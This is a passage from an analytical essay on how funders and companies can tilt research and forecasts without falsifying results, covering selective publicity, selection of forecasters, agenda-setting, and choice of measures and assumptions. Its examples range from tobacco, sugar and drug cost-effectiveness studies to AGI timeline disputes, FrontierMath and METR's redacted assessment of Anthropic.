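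AI forecasting has no such rules. Its methods vary widely and give answers decades apart, so a funder has plenty to choose from. At least for timelines, it also has no equivalent of the trial that counted deaths until AGI arrives or clearly fails to. The conditions for industrial selection are therefore present, but whether it has happened depends on whether funders have favored one side.

### Passing on the convenient results

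A company can also shift opinion without paying for research, by choosing which honest results people hear about. In 1954 the tobacco industry sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policy makers a pamphlet that emphasized research favorable to cigarettes. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) models how much this strategy could achieve.

In their model, scientists compare an old treatment, which works 50% of the time, with a new one that works slightly more often. They openly share all their results and usually come to agree that the new treatment is better. Policy makers do no research themselves. They start out doubting the new treatment, and they hear from some of the scientists and from a propagandist. The propagandist sees every result, all of them real, and passes on only those that happen to favor the old treatment.

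Let $B_t$ be the probability that a policy maker gives to the truth in round $t$. On average,

$$B_{t+1} = Y_S \times Y_P \times B_t$$

where $Y_S$ is the effect of hearing from the scientists, which is always above 1, and $Y_P$ is the effect of the propagandist, which is always below 1. If the product of the two is below 1, policy makers become more and more confident of the wrong answer while the scientists are settling on the right one. Weatherall and colleagues found that this happened under many of the conditions they tried.

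The propagandist relies on studies that come out wrong by chance. Suppose the new treatment works 55% of the time. If each study has 10 patients, the treatment will fail more often than it succeeds in about 26% of studies. With 100 patients the figure is 13%, and with 1,000 it is below 0.1%. The strategy works best when studies are small and the true difference is slight. Adding scientists can make things worse if policy makers keep listening to the same number of them, because the extra scientists mostly give the propagandist more misleading results to choose from.

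Some of the effect comes from double counting, since a policy maker can hear the same result from both a scientist and the propagandist. When Weatherall and colleagues removed the double counting, the propagandist had less influence, but the overall pattern stayed the same. A more serious simplification is that the policy makers never question the propagandist's motives, though real officials sometimes do. Still, Schöppl (2025), in *Industry influencing collective scientific reasoning*, used a less simplified model of how scientists investigate and argue, and concluded that an industry that filters what it shares is a plausible threat.

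Weatherall and colleagues also modeled a company that runs its own studies and publishes only the convenient ones, as the makers of antidepressants did. Passing on other people's results was often more effective, especially when many scientists were working on a hard question. Doing so is also cheaper and harder to detect. A company could combine this with industrial selection by paying for more research by scientists whose methods suit it, then publicizing their results.

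Even a well-meaning intermediary can make people slower to learn the truth. In one version of the model, a journalist always reported one result for each side. The policy makers still moved toward the truth, but much more slowly than when the journalist reported everything.

This is relevant to AI because sincere forecasts of when AGI will arrive differ so much. Someone who wants urgent regulation can quote only the early dates without misquoting anybody, and someone who opposes it can do the same with the late ones.

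### How far selection can move an average

The size of a selection effect is easy to calculate if we know who holds which view and how likely each person is to get money. Let $x$ be a person's forecast, in years until AGI, and $w$ the chance that a funder pays that person. The average forecast among funded people is $E[wx]/E[w]$, where $E$ means the average over everyone. Subtracting the overall average, $E[x]$, gives

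$$\text{funded average} - \text{overall average} = \frac{E[wx] - E[w]E[x]}{E[w]} = \frac{\text{Cov}(w, x)}{E[w]}$$

The covariance, $\text{Cov}(w,x)$, measures whether $w$ and $x$ rise and fall together. It is zero if funding has nothing to do with people's forecasts, and negative if people who expect AGI soon are more likely to get money.

In a hypothetical example, three equally large groups of forecasters expect AGI in 5, 15 and 40 years, and a funder prefers forecasters who predict early dates.

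| Forecast | Share of all forecasters | Chance of funding | Share of funded forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 1/3 | 0.6 | 60% |
| 15 years | 1/3 | 0.3 | 30% |
| 40 years | 1/3 | 0.1 | 10% |

The overall average is 20 years. The average chance of funding is 1/3 and the covariance is about −2.83, so by the formula the funded average is 8.5 years lower, at 11.5 years. The median, which forecasters report more often, falls from 15 years to 5. If the funder has the opposite preference, with chances of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, the funded average is 29 years.

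Most readers see a mixture of funded and unfunded work. Suppose each researcher writes one paper if unfunded and three if funded. The average forecast across papers is then 16.6 years. Now add Holman and Bruner's newcomers, and suppose that each group's share of the next generation equals its share of the papers. If the funder's preferences stay the same, the average forecast across that generation's papers is 13.6 years, even though nobody in either generation has changed their forecast because of money.

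This can happen even if the funder never looks at anyone's forecast. The funder might prefer people who work with data on computing power, or people its staff already know. If those people tend to expect AGI earlier or later than others do, the covariance will not be zero.

As with any funding effect, the shift may or may not be an error. If AGI is in fact 10 years away in this example, the funder's choices have made the average more accurate.

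### Optimists in AI research

People also select themselves into AI research before any funder is involved. AI Impacts, which ran the large surveys of AI researchers, argued in *Selection bias from optimistic experts* that people who expect fast progress are more likely to go into AI, and that those who expect human-level AI soon are more likely to work on AGI. If so, expert forecasts will be too early on average, even if the experts reason as well as anyone else.

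*Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?* (Grace, 2015) compares AGI researchers with other AI researchers, using predictions made since 2000 from a collection of public predictions compiled by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organization. The AGI researchers' median predicted date was 18 years earlier, and about 85% of them were more optimistic than the median AI researcher. The result of a poll of "experts" can therefore move by nearly two decades depending on how many of each group it includes.

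The comparison used only 13 statements from AGI researchers and 16 from other AI researchers. A colleague of Grace's had sorted people into groups quickly, mostly from his knowledge of the field, and probably already knew some of their predictions. AI Impacts treated the gap of roughly two decades as about the most that selection could explain, since some of it might come from AGI researchers knowing more.

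It is hard to say how much. Write $x_0$ for what a person expected before joining a field and $\Delta$ for how much their forecast has changed since. The gap between AGI researchers and other AI researchers is then

$$\bar{x}_{\text{AGI}} - \bar{x}_{\text{AI}} = (\bar{x}_{0,\text{AGI}} - \bar{x}_{0,\text{AI}}) + (\bar{\Delta}_{\text{AGI}} - \bar{\Delta}_{\text{AI}})$$

where the bars mean group averages. The first bracket is selection. The second includes whatever people learned on the job, but also any tendency to become overoptimistic about their own projects. A survey taken on a single date measures only the sum.

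Grace considered whether the spread of the forecasts could separate these explanations, but the patterns expected under each look much alike, and all roughly fit the data. If AGI researchers were overoptimistic about their own work, they might halve every waiting time. If selection were responsible, their forecasts should resemble those of the more optimistic AI researchers. If they had real expertise, they might agree with one another more closely, or rule out dates that other people still considered possible.

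Knowing what people thought before they joined would help, but it would not be conclusive. Some people may have gone into AGI research early because they understood something that others had missed, in which case they would be right even though they would show up as a selection effect.

People with early dates may also be more likely to publish them. In *Publication biases toward shorter predictions*, AI Impacts pointed out that someone who expects human-level AI in ten years has more reason to write a book about it than someone who expects it in a hundred. Record-keeping can add to this bias. Suppose ten authors write about the year 2050, and each expects human-level AI in a different decade of the century. Those who expect it before 2050 will mention it and the others will not, so a collector of predictions will find only the early ones. An older version of the MIRI collection had this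 kind of bias. It counted Ray Kurzweil's bet with Mitchell Kapor that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029 as a prediction by Kurzweil but not by Kapor.

AI Impacts estimated the size of these effects by comparing public statements with surveys, which people answer whether or not they have something striking to say. The median date predicted in the surveys was less than a decade later than in the statements.

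All of these figures are old, and the field has changed since. When Grace wrote, AGI research was a small specialty within AI. Now several of the largest AI companies say AGI is their goal, so the distinction between AGI researchers and other AI researchers means much less. Optimism about AGI is also a less important reason to join the field, because AI has become a well-paid career for people with no particular view about AGI. An 18-year correction based on predictions from before 2015 should therefore not be applied to a forecast made today.

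The broader consensus has also moved toward the optimists. The median prediction in the MIRI collection put human-level AI in the 2030s, which Grace called "kind of alarmingly soon". By early 2026, the Metaculus community's median for AGI was about 2033. Moving the AGI researchers' dates two decades later to correct for selection would have put them further from what most forecasters now think. This is limited evidence in favor of expertise, since Metaculus users choose to take part and may themselves be selected for optimism.

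### Which beliefs steered Open Philanthropy's grants

In the best-known accusation against a funder of AI safety work, Yudkowsky (December 2025) charged in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* that a belief in long timelines had controlled Open Philanthropy's grants. One might instead expect such funders to favor short timelines, since people who think AGI is close have more reason to ask them for money. That would add to any tilt toward early AGI forecasts that results from who joins the field.

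Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded MIRI, which had sought money from Open Philanthropy, so he was not neutral. He believed that until the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, Open Philanthropy had thought AGI was about 30 years away and had put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% or less. He cited two reports by its staff, including Cotra's biological anchors report, and recalled staff telling him that MIRI's chances of a grant depended on roughly those views. He invited people to prove him wrong by showing that someone with shorter timelines, or a higher estimate of the danger, had controlled a substantial amount of money. He would not accept evidence that Open Philanthropy had only let such people speak.

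Most of the replies below come from the discussion on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers. Holden Karnofsky, who oversaw Open Philanthropy's work on AI risk from 2016 to 2022, largely confirmed the part about timelines. In 2021 he had put a 50% chance on transformative AI by 2060, even later than Cotra's median. He has since moved to more than 50% by about 2031. He accepted that people might fairly call his old timelines bad, depending on how foreseeable they think the change was.

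But Karnofsky denied that the median had determined the grants. He had also put at least a 10% chance on transformative AI by 2036, which he considered plenty of reason to act urgently. He said he had spent a lot of time on what Open Philanthropy should do if it had only ten, five or three years. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, argued that most of Open Philanthropy's AI safety money had gone to work aimed at scenarios with shorter timelines and greater danger than its supposed official view. He said many staff thought their grants could make more difference in those scenarios.

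This is a sensible way to give out money. Suppose a funder thinks there is a 20% chance of AGI within 15 years, and that a grant can do five times as much good in that case as in the other. A grant that helps only if AGI comes early has an expected value of 0.2 × 5 = 1, while one that helps only if it comes late has an expected value of 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. The funder should prefer the first grant, even though it thinks AGI will probably come late. It may then fund researchers whose timelines are much shorter than its own. We therefore cannot infer the sign of $\text{Cov}(w,x)$ from what a funder believes.

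Shlegeris admitted that he did not know how to measure his claim about where most of the money went. His best evidence is a 2016 statement by Karnofsky, who wrote that believing in a more than 10% chance of very advanced AI within 20 years was important to how highly Open Philanthropy ranked the cause. Karnofsky added that AI would probably still have been a focus area without that belief, but a lower priority. He published this nine years before the argument, so hindsight cannot have affected it.

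Yudkowsky was not persuaded. He thought a funder who considers the danger distant and unlikely, and pays for some work just in case, will mostly get papers that do more harm than good. But his complaint is about the quality of the work, and the grants could still have been aimed at short timelines.

These replies are mainly about grants for technical safety research. The thread has less evidence about forecasting, and that evidence does not fit a single official view. Tom Davidson's model, which Open Philanthropy published two months after ChatGPT's release, gave significantly shorter timelines than Cotra's. A cynic might suspect that the funder held it back until short timelines became respectable, but someone who worked on the model's engineering said that the basic argument existed by December 2021 and that the report was nearly final well before ChatGPT. In *lukeprog's quick takes*, Luke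 Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy also said that the organization had no single institutional view and that his own had been pessimistic since 2010.

In another exchange, Yudkowsky suggested that a funder could hire superforecasters, who are chosen for their accurate records in earlier contests, and get the low estimates it wanted. A commenter answered that the superforecasters had been much more conservative than Open Philanthropy. In 2022 they predicted that the most expensive AI training run of 2024 would cost $35 million, whereas Cotra's report had predicted in 2020 that one would cost $1 billion by 2025. If the funder had been picking forecasters who agreed with it, it would have picked less conservative ones.

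Yudkowsky replied that a funder might want disagreement, but only the comfortable kind. He said Open Philanthropy's contest for challenges to its views on AI had given all the prize money to entries arguing for longer timelines or lower risk. The commenter pointed out that one could just as easily invent a reason for a funder to want extreme forecasts, which would make its own views look moderate. The commenter added that one contest and one forecasting tournament were not much evidence for either explanation. Yudkowsky then accepted that the superforecasters might have made an honest mistake.

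Choosing grantees by reputation could matter even if the grantmakers ignored timelines. According to one commenter, Open Philanthropy wrote that it had considered giving MIRI between $500,000 and $1.5 million in an early grant, and had chosen the lowest amount partly because of the signal it would send. The commenter had also heard a rumor that academics had told Open Philanthropy's staff that MIRI were cranks. If worries about reputation affected many grants, they would have moved money away from people with short timelines, because in those years such people were often the least respectable.

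Yudkowsky had also accused "Oxford EA", the part of the effective altruism movement based around Oxford University, of believing in long timelines. (Effective altruism tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time.) He seems to have been wrong. In the Effective Altruism Forum copy of the discussion, the philosopher Toby Ord described an exercise he had run in 2017 with eight people at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, himself included. Without seeing one another's answers, they gave median dates for AGI of 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079. The middle of these, 2034, is close to the Metaculus median nine years after the exercise. The range of answers would also make selective sharing easy, since someone could truthfully report that an Oxford researcher expected AGI in 2024, or in 2079.

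Some people who expected AI early kept quiet about it. One commenter remembered a private talk in 2018 by about two people whom Open Philanthropy worked closely with or treated as senior advisers. They took short timelines seriously but insisted on confidentiality, because they feared that others would conclude that AI was important to build but not that it was dangerous. AI Impacts listed reasons why early predictions get more publicity, but knew of no strong reason why later ones would, apart from the novelty of a very distant date. Such secrecy is another reason, and it would have made the public record look more conservative than private opinion.

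The participants disagreed about whether the old timelines were bad. The commenter titotal objected that AGI has not arrived, so nobody can yet say whose date was wrong. Matthew Barnett noted that Cotra had forecast a very demanding milestone, AI that could make the world economy grow ten times as fast, or by 20% to 30% a year. He still considered a median of around 2050 reasonable for that.

The discussion establishes that Open Philanthropy's leading figures had late medians before ChatGPT. Karnofsky's 2016 statement is the only evidence from the time that bears directly on whether those medians controlled the grants, and it favors the funder. The rest is mostly people's recollections of decisions that they, their colleagues or their rivals made. Nobody produced a list of applicants showing their beliefs about timelines and whether they got the money, which is needed to calculate the covariance.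 Yudkowsky thought that selection was only part of the problem, and that researchers also knew "implicitly where their bread is buttered". He had no estimate of how much each contributed.

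## Choosing what is asked and measured

A funder can shape a field by choosing what researchers study, even if it ignores what they believe. Suppose a snack company pays for fifty careful studies of exercise and body weight. All fifty may be correct. But if few others have paid for similar work on snacks, readers will probably overestimate how much inactivity contributes to weight gain.

In the notation used earlier, agenda-setting changes $\theta$, what the studies measure, while the error $b$ can be zero in every one of them.

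### What companies pay to find out

*The Influence of Industry Sponsorship on the Research Agenda* (Fabbri, Lai and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 36 articles on how companies affect research agendas in different fields. According to the University of Sydney (2018), where Fabbri worked, 19 of these showed that companies tend to favor questions about things they can sell.

In Research Career's *Research risked by corporate distortion*, Fabbri said that medical companies tend to pay for research on drugs and devices, and food companies for research on single nutrients rather than whole diets. A company can add a vitamin to a cereal and advertise it, but it can make little commercial use of a finding that people should eat more beans.

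Fabbri and colleagues concluded in a scoping review that corporate interests can pull research away from the questions that matter most for public health. Lisa Bero, who co-wrote the review, went further at a workshop, saying that sponsors' agendas rarely align with public health (National Academies, *Sponsor Influences on the Quality and Independence of Health Research*, 2023). The review better supports the weaker claim, because it maps the existing research and does not estimate how large an effect is.

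Some of the tilt is also harmless. We want drug companies to test their own drugs, and the public loses only if nobody else funds the neglected questions. To check this, we need to know what other funders support, and the evidence often leaves this out. For example, *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* cites another study by Fabbri, in which 40% of research projects sponsored by the food industry were about lack of exercise and 10% were about highly processed food. This suggests that industry funding affects which topics are studied, but publicly funded researchers may favor exercise too.

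Researchers also disagree about whether industry money has skewed academic agendas at all. *Whose shoulders is health research standing on?* cites several who found no significant skew. It also points out a weakness on both sides, since most of the evidence comes from case studies or from asking researchers, who may not notice what influences their choice of topic.

### Sugar and fat

The best-known case of a company or trade group steering attention toward another possible cause comes from the sugar industry. In the 1950s, early evidence suggested that sugar might contribute to coronary heart disease. In *Sugar Industry and Coronary Heart Disease Research*, Kearns and colleagues (2016) used internal documents of a trade group, the Sugar Research Foundation, to work out how the group responded.

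In 1965 the foundation sponsored its first project on heart disease, a review of existing research that Harvard nutrition scientists wrote for the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The review singled out fat and cholesterol as the dietary causes of heart disease and played down the evidence against sugar. The foundation kept its funding secret. According to *Re-evaluating Cardiovascular Risk*, the foundation also told the scientists which papers it was unhappy with and wanted addressed.

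The foundation then paid for animal research, which *Sugar industry sponsorship of germ-free rodent studies linking sucrose to hyperlipidemia* reconstructs from the same kind of documents. Between 1967 and 1971, W.F.R. Pover at the University of Birmingham compared ordinary rats with rats that had no gut bacteria. The results suggested to the foundation that gut bacteria help sugar raise blood fat levels. They also suggested a possible link between sugar and an enzyme that earlier researchers had associated with bladder cancer. The foundation ended the project without publishing the results.

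How much difference the money made is less clear. *Re-evaluating Cardiovascular Risk* cites some historians who argue that scientists already leaned toward blaming fat and that the industry merely took advantage of this. The case against sugar was also weak at the time. *Fat, Sugar, Whole Grains and Heart Disease* notes that it relied mainly on comparing diets and heart disease across countries, which differ in many other ways. One review can hardly have caused all of the later focus on fat. The same article reports that most experts considered saturated fat the main dietary cause of heart disease from about 1974 to 2014, before opinion moved back toward sugar.

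This case also involved more than agenda-setting. A review that covered only fat could have been accurate and still left readers uninformed about sugar. But the Harvard scientists discussed sugar and discounted the evidence about it while a sponsor with a stake in the answer commented on their sources. Ending the rat study was closer to what the antidepressant makers did with their failed trials.

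### Blaming users or platforms

Social media research allows a more systematic look at which topics researchers choose, because so many of its authors have worked with the companies they study. Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026), in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, examined 295 articles from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals to see whether any author had worked for Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, taken their money, or collaborated with their employees. They counted a tie if it fell within the journal's disclosure window of three to five years.

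By this standard, 49% of the articles had industry ties. Only 20% of all the articles mentioned a tie anywhere in the text, so fewer than half of those with ties disclosed them. The definition is broad, since a Google grant counts even if the article is about Facebook. But the public records the researchers used miss many ties. When they checked the records against journal editors' résumés, the records showed only 14% of the years in which a company had funded an editor.

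Bak-Coleman and colleagues then sorted the articles into five topics according to which earlier work they cited. If the companies had no influence on topics, about half of the articles in each group should have ties. That was roughly true for mental health, political behavior and the analysis of social networks. But ties were unusually common in work on why people share misinformation and uncommon in work on platform dynamics, which is more likely to trace harm to the platforms. One would expect this pattern if companies preferred research that puts responsibility on users.

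A large number of articles on a topic can make up for low scientific interest in each one. Articles on sharing misinformation got half as many citations each as those on platform dynamics, but there were nearly twice as many of them, so the two topics had similar totals. Across all topics, tied articles got about twice as much attention as independent ones, counting citations, policy documents, news and social media.

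Bak-Coleman and colleagues say they cannot tell whether ties changed what scientists studied or companies supported scientists who already worked on convenient topics. The second explanation is plausible, because 10% of the authors accounted for 79% of the years of company support. Articles with ties may also attract attention because their authors have data that others cannot get. The share of articles with ties rose from 2020, so a topic that became popular around then would have more ties even if no company cared about it. The study compares topics rather than findings, so it contains no evidence that authors with ties reached conclusions friendlier to the companies than independent authors who studied the same topic.

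### The same progress on different measures

People who track AI progress also have to choose what to measure: the computing power developers use, benchmark scores, the length of tasks AI can complete, the number of people who use it, or its effect on economic output. These measures can give very different impressions of progress even when nobody makes a mistake.

Benchmark scores are a good example because they cannot go above 100%. A common way to model a score is

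$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a-d)}}$$

where $a$ is the ability of the AI system and $d$ is the difficulty of the test. Suppose ability starts at 0 and rises by exactly 1 every year. Test A has a difficulty of 1 and test B a difficulty of 4. Suppose also that the length of task the system can complete quadruples every year.

| Year | Score on test A | Score on test B | Length of task |
|---|---|---|---|
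| 0 | 27% | 2% | 15 minutes |
| 1 | 50% | 5% | 1 hour |
| 2 | 73% | 12% | 4 hours |
| 3 | 88% | 27% | 16 hours |
| 4 | 95% | 50% | 64 hours |

Progress is steady in this example. But on test A, yearly gains fall from 23 points in the first year to 7 in the last, so progress appears to slow down. On test B, they rise from 3 points to 23, so it appears to speed up. A funder could give either impression by choosing which test to fund.

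The choice of subject matters as much as the choice of scale. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about METR's measurements, reports that the time horizon of recent models has doubled about every three and a half months. That is more than tenfold growth a year, compared with about threefold at the older seven-month pace. The post adds that all the tasks involve coding, which AI companies have put particular effort into.

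To see how much this could matter, let $g_k$ be the rate of progress in one kind of work, $v_k$ that work's share of everything we care about, and $m_k$ its share of the published measurements. A reader who takes the measurements at face value will be off by

$$\sum_k (m_k - v_k)\, g_k$$

Suppose AI improves by 100% a year at coding and 10% a year at everything else, and coding makes up 10% of the work that matters but 80% of the measurements. The reader will think AI is improving by 82% a year, when the figure weighted by the work that matters is 19%. A forecaster might still reasonably give coding extra weight, because it helps companies build better AI.

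METR has also published a result in the opposite direction. In its early 2025 trial, experienced open-source developers did some tasks with AI and some without, and tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). That result is now out of date. In February 2026 METR said that AI was probably speeding developers up more than it had a year earlier, but that its newer data were very weak evidence of how much. It had cut developers' pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which affected who took part, and it could not reliably time people who ran several AI agents at once.

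Two more recent figures, both about Anthropic, also leave different impressions of how large a change AI has made. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reports METR's finding that the company's models improved about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as they had before. Meanwhile, staff informally reported that AI was speeding them up about twelvefold.

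Cotra, who now works at METR but did not work on its assessment, argues that both could be right. Her reasoning goes as follows.

1. Models improve because of better methods and because of more computing power. If AI speeds up only the methods, they must improve roughly two to three times as fast for overall progress to double.
2. Finding better methods takes both labor and experiments, and the experiments need computing power. If the two matter equally and computing power grows as before, a labor speedup of $L$ makes the methods improve only $\sqrt{L}$ times as fast. So $L$ has to be about 4 to 9.
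3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises the required speedup over time. Cotra's rough guess for the present is 10.

That is close to what the staff reported, although Cotra calls the estimate very uncertain. The agreement is also weaker evidence than it looks, because people can overstate how much AI helps them. METR explained in a May 2026 survey report that measures of speed go up when people do extra tasks that are easy with AI but that they would otherwise have skipped. For example, if an engineer makes an unneeded chart in five minutes instead of an hour, that counts as a twelvefold speedup.

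Revenue avoids this problem, since it depends on what customers will pay. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd found that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in 2026 when he wrote. This apparent acceleration could reflect Anthropic's rising share of the total, since Anthropic had been growing tenfold a year and OpenAI three- to fourfold. If one company starts with 90% of revenue and grows 3.5-fold every year while the other grows tenfold, total revenue grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third, even though neither company's growth rate changes.

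### A benchmark that OpenAI paid for

FrontierMath is a set of very hard math problems that Epoch AI created to test AI models. OpenAI commissioned 300 of them, and many of the mathematicians who contributed did not know this. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI owns the problems and has access to the solutions, except the solutions to 50 problems that Epoch AI was preparing for independent tests. Epoch AI can test any company's models and publish the results, but needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems and answers.

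Epoch AI also needed permission under the contract to publicly disclose OpenAI's involvement. It asked before announcing the benchmark in November 2024 and received permission shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model that December. Epoch AI then named OpenAI as a supporter, but did not yet explain who owned the problems or had the solutions. The contract did not stop Epoch AI from telling contributors that an AI company was paying, and Epoch AI later acknowledged that it should have done so more systematically.

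The idea for a harder math test came from Epoch AI, not OpenAI. Epoch AI approached several possible funders, and the investor Nat Friedman had paid for a pilot. But OpenAI's money helped determine which benchmark Epoch AI could afford to build, and a company whose models are good at math benefits when people judge progress by math.

Having the solutions could also make the scores themselves too high. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems, but a developer can also use a test to choose among versions of a model. Suppose ten versions would each solve 25% of all problems of this kind. On 300 problems, their scores would typically vary by about 2.5 percentage points by chance, and the best of the ten would score about 29%.

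The 50 reserved problems are a sensible safeguard, but they can detect only a large error. Scores on so few problems vary by about 6 points, so a model would have to score about 13 points lower on them than on the other 250 before we could rule out chance with 95% confidence. Nothing in Epoch AI's account indicates that OpenAI's access inflated any score. The episode is good evidence that a sponsor can influence what gets measured and how soon the public learns who paid, but it does not show whether the measurements were biased.

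### The evidence Anthropic redacted

METR's assessment of Anthropic raises a similar problem, although Anthropic gave METR no money, only free use of its models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews, and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power and AI use.

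The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 this score has grown 1.9 times as fast as before (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. METR suggested that this gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

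The date an analyst chooses for splitting the trend can matter even more. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an earlier analysis of Anthropic's models, found that growth in the index sped up 1.86-fold if the split came at Claude Opus 4.5. Moving the split to Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, raised the speedup to 4.28-fold, but the later trend then covered only about two months.

An analyst's conclusions also depend on which models they can see. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could argue that there was a single jump and otherwise no change of pace. He thinks the internal models rule this out. Outsiders therefore need the company's permission to measure this trend properly.

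Anthropic gave METR access but had the right to redact non-public information. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR could still publish its overall conclusions, and it included a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

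This is better than what happened with the antidepressant trials, where readers often did not know that anything was missing. The redactions prevent independent checking, but they are not evidence that METR's estimate is too high or too low. METR said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another analyst with the same documents might have reached a different number. METR has at least been willing to criticize Anthropic after seeing private material, saying in a May 2026 review that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion.

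Anthropic's August report is a clearer example of how a true statement can leave the wrong impression. Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the published version described a significant speedup from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version, which METR read, gave a central estimate slightly under 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private report and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

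The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling of the pace of progress as a threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic sells AI, so it had reason to advertise fast progress, but it also had reason to avoid a figure above 2, which would have raised questions about safety.

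## Choosing the assumptions

Company-funded models are a closer comparison for AI forecasting than company-funded drug trials are, because whoever builds a model has more control over the result. A trial's result depends on whether patients recover, so it can disappoint the company that paid for it. A model combines measurements with the modeler's assumptions about what has not been measured, and forecasts of AGI rely heavily on such assumptions.

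### Whether a drug is worth its price

Before a health service or insurer agrees to pay for a new treatment, it often wants to know how much each extra year of healthy life will cost. The usual measure is

$$\text{cost-effectiveness ratio} = \frac{C_B - C_A}{E_B - E_A}$$

where $C_B$ and $E_B$ are the cost and health benefit of the new treatment, and $C_A$ and $E_A$ are those of the existing alternative. Analysts count the benefit in quality-adjusted life years, in which a year of poor health counts for less than a year of good health. A lower ratio means better value. A trial may cover only a year or two of treatment, so the analyst often has to assume what happens to patients afterwards.

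Xie and Zhou (2022), in *Industry sponsorship bias in cost effectiveness analysis*, used a registry at Tufts University to compare 8,192 cost-effectiveness analyses published between 1976 and 2021. Industry had paid for 2,437 of them, wholly or in part. Xie and Zhou asked how often the cost-effectiveness ratio fell below $50,000, $100,000 and $150,000 per quality-adjusted life year, figures that health systems often treat as the most they will pay. They adjusted for the disease, the type of treatment, the region, the period and several features of the method.

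| Threshold | Odds ratio for industry-sponsored analyses | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | 2.06 | 1.82 to 2.33 |
| $100,000 | 2.95 | 2.52 to 3.44 |
| $150,000 | 3.34 | 2.80 to 3.99 |

As with the tobacco reviews, odds ratios make the gap look larger than it is. Before adjustment, 78% of industry-sponsored analyses reported a cost-effectiveness ratio below $50,000, compared with 65% of the others. At $150,000, the figures were about 93% and 81%. Xie and Zhou also compared the size of the cost-effectiveness ratios in the 5,877 analyses where the new treatment was both better and more expensive, and found that industry's were 33% lower.

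Xie and Zhou found the gap in analyses that relied on models, but found no significant difference between sponsors in analyses that used patient data collected alongside a trial. One would expect this if sponsors influence the result through assumptions, since a model gives the analyst more assumptions to choose. The gap was also clear among analyses with a good quality rating (above 3 out of 7).

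But these analyses covered different products, and Xie and Zhou could not judge whether each one compared its product with a sensible alternative. *Industry sponsored bias in cost effectiveness analyses* (John-Baptiste and Bell, 2010) discusses an earlier comparison in which about 95% of 138 industry-sponsored analyses were favorable, against 50% of the rest. As John-Baptiste and Bell point out, companies run early cost-effectiveness analyses to decide which products to drop. The products they keep should look like good value even in an honest analysis, so some of the gap may be a difference in $\theta$, in the notation used earlier.

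British data allow us to compare different analyses of the same product. NICE, the agency that advises the National Health Service on new treatments, used to receive one analysis from the manufacturer and commission another from a university group. Miners, Garau and Fidan (2005), in *Comparing estimates of cost effectiveness submitted to the National Institute*, compared the two for 27 appraisals. The manufacturer's cost-effectiveness ratio was lower in 21, higher in 4 and the same in 2.

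In *Exploration of the difference in results of economic submissions*, Chauhan, Miners and Fischer (2007) then looked for the inputs responsible. Manufacturers' estimates of their own products' benefit, $E_B$, were higher than the university group's in 13 of 29 appraisals, about what chance would produce. The two groups differed instead on the benefit of the competing treatment, $E_A$, which manufacturers put higher in only 7 of 29, and on the cost of the manufacturer's own product, $C_B$, which manufacturers put higher in only 9 of 32.

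Small differences in these inputs can change the ratio a lot, because it depends on differences between similar numbers. Suppose a new drug costs $30,000 and gives patients 5.0 healthy years, while the old one costs $10,000 and gives them 4.5. The ratio is $20,000 / 0.5, or $40,000 per healthy year. If the manufacturer instead assumes that its drug costs 10% less and that the old drug gives 4.4 healthy years, the ratio falls to $17,000 / 0.6, or about $28,300. Neither change would look strange to a reviewer, but together they lower the ratio by 29%.

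Chauhan and colleagues had hoped to trace the gap to particular inputs, such as drug prices or rates of disease. They gave up because the two models of the same treatment were often built so differently that the researchers could not match their inputs. Anyone trying to explain why two AI forecasts differ may have the same problem.

The university groups may not have been neutral either. They worked under contract to a public health system that pays for the drugs, and a high ratio helps that system bargain for a lower price. We can tell from the comparison that the two sides tended to reach different results, but not which side was closer to the truth.

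### What climate policy would cost

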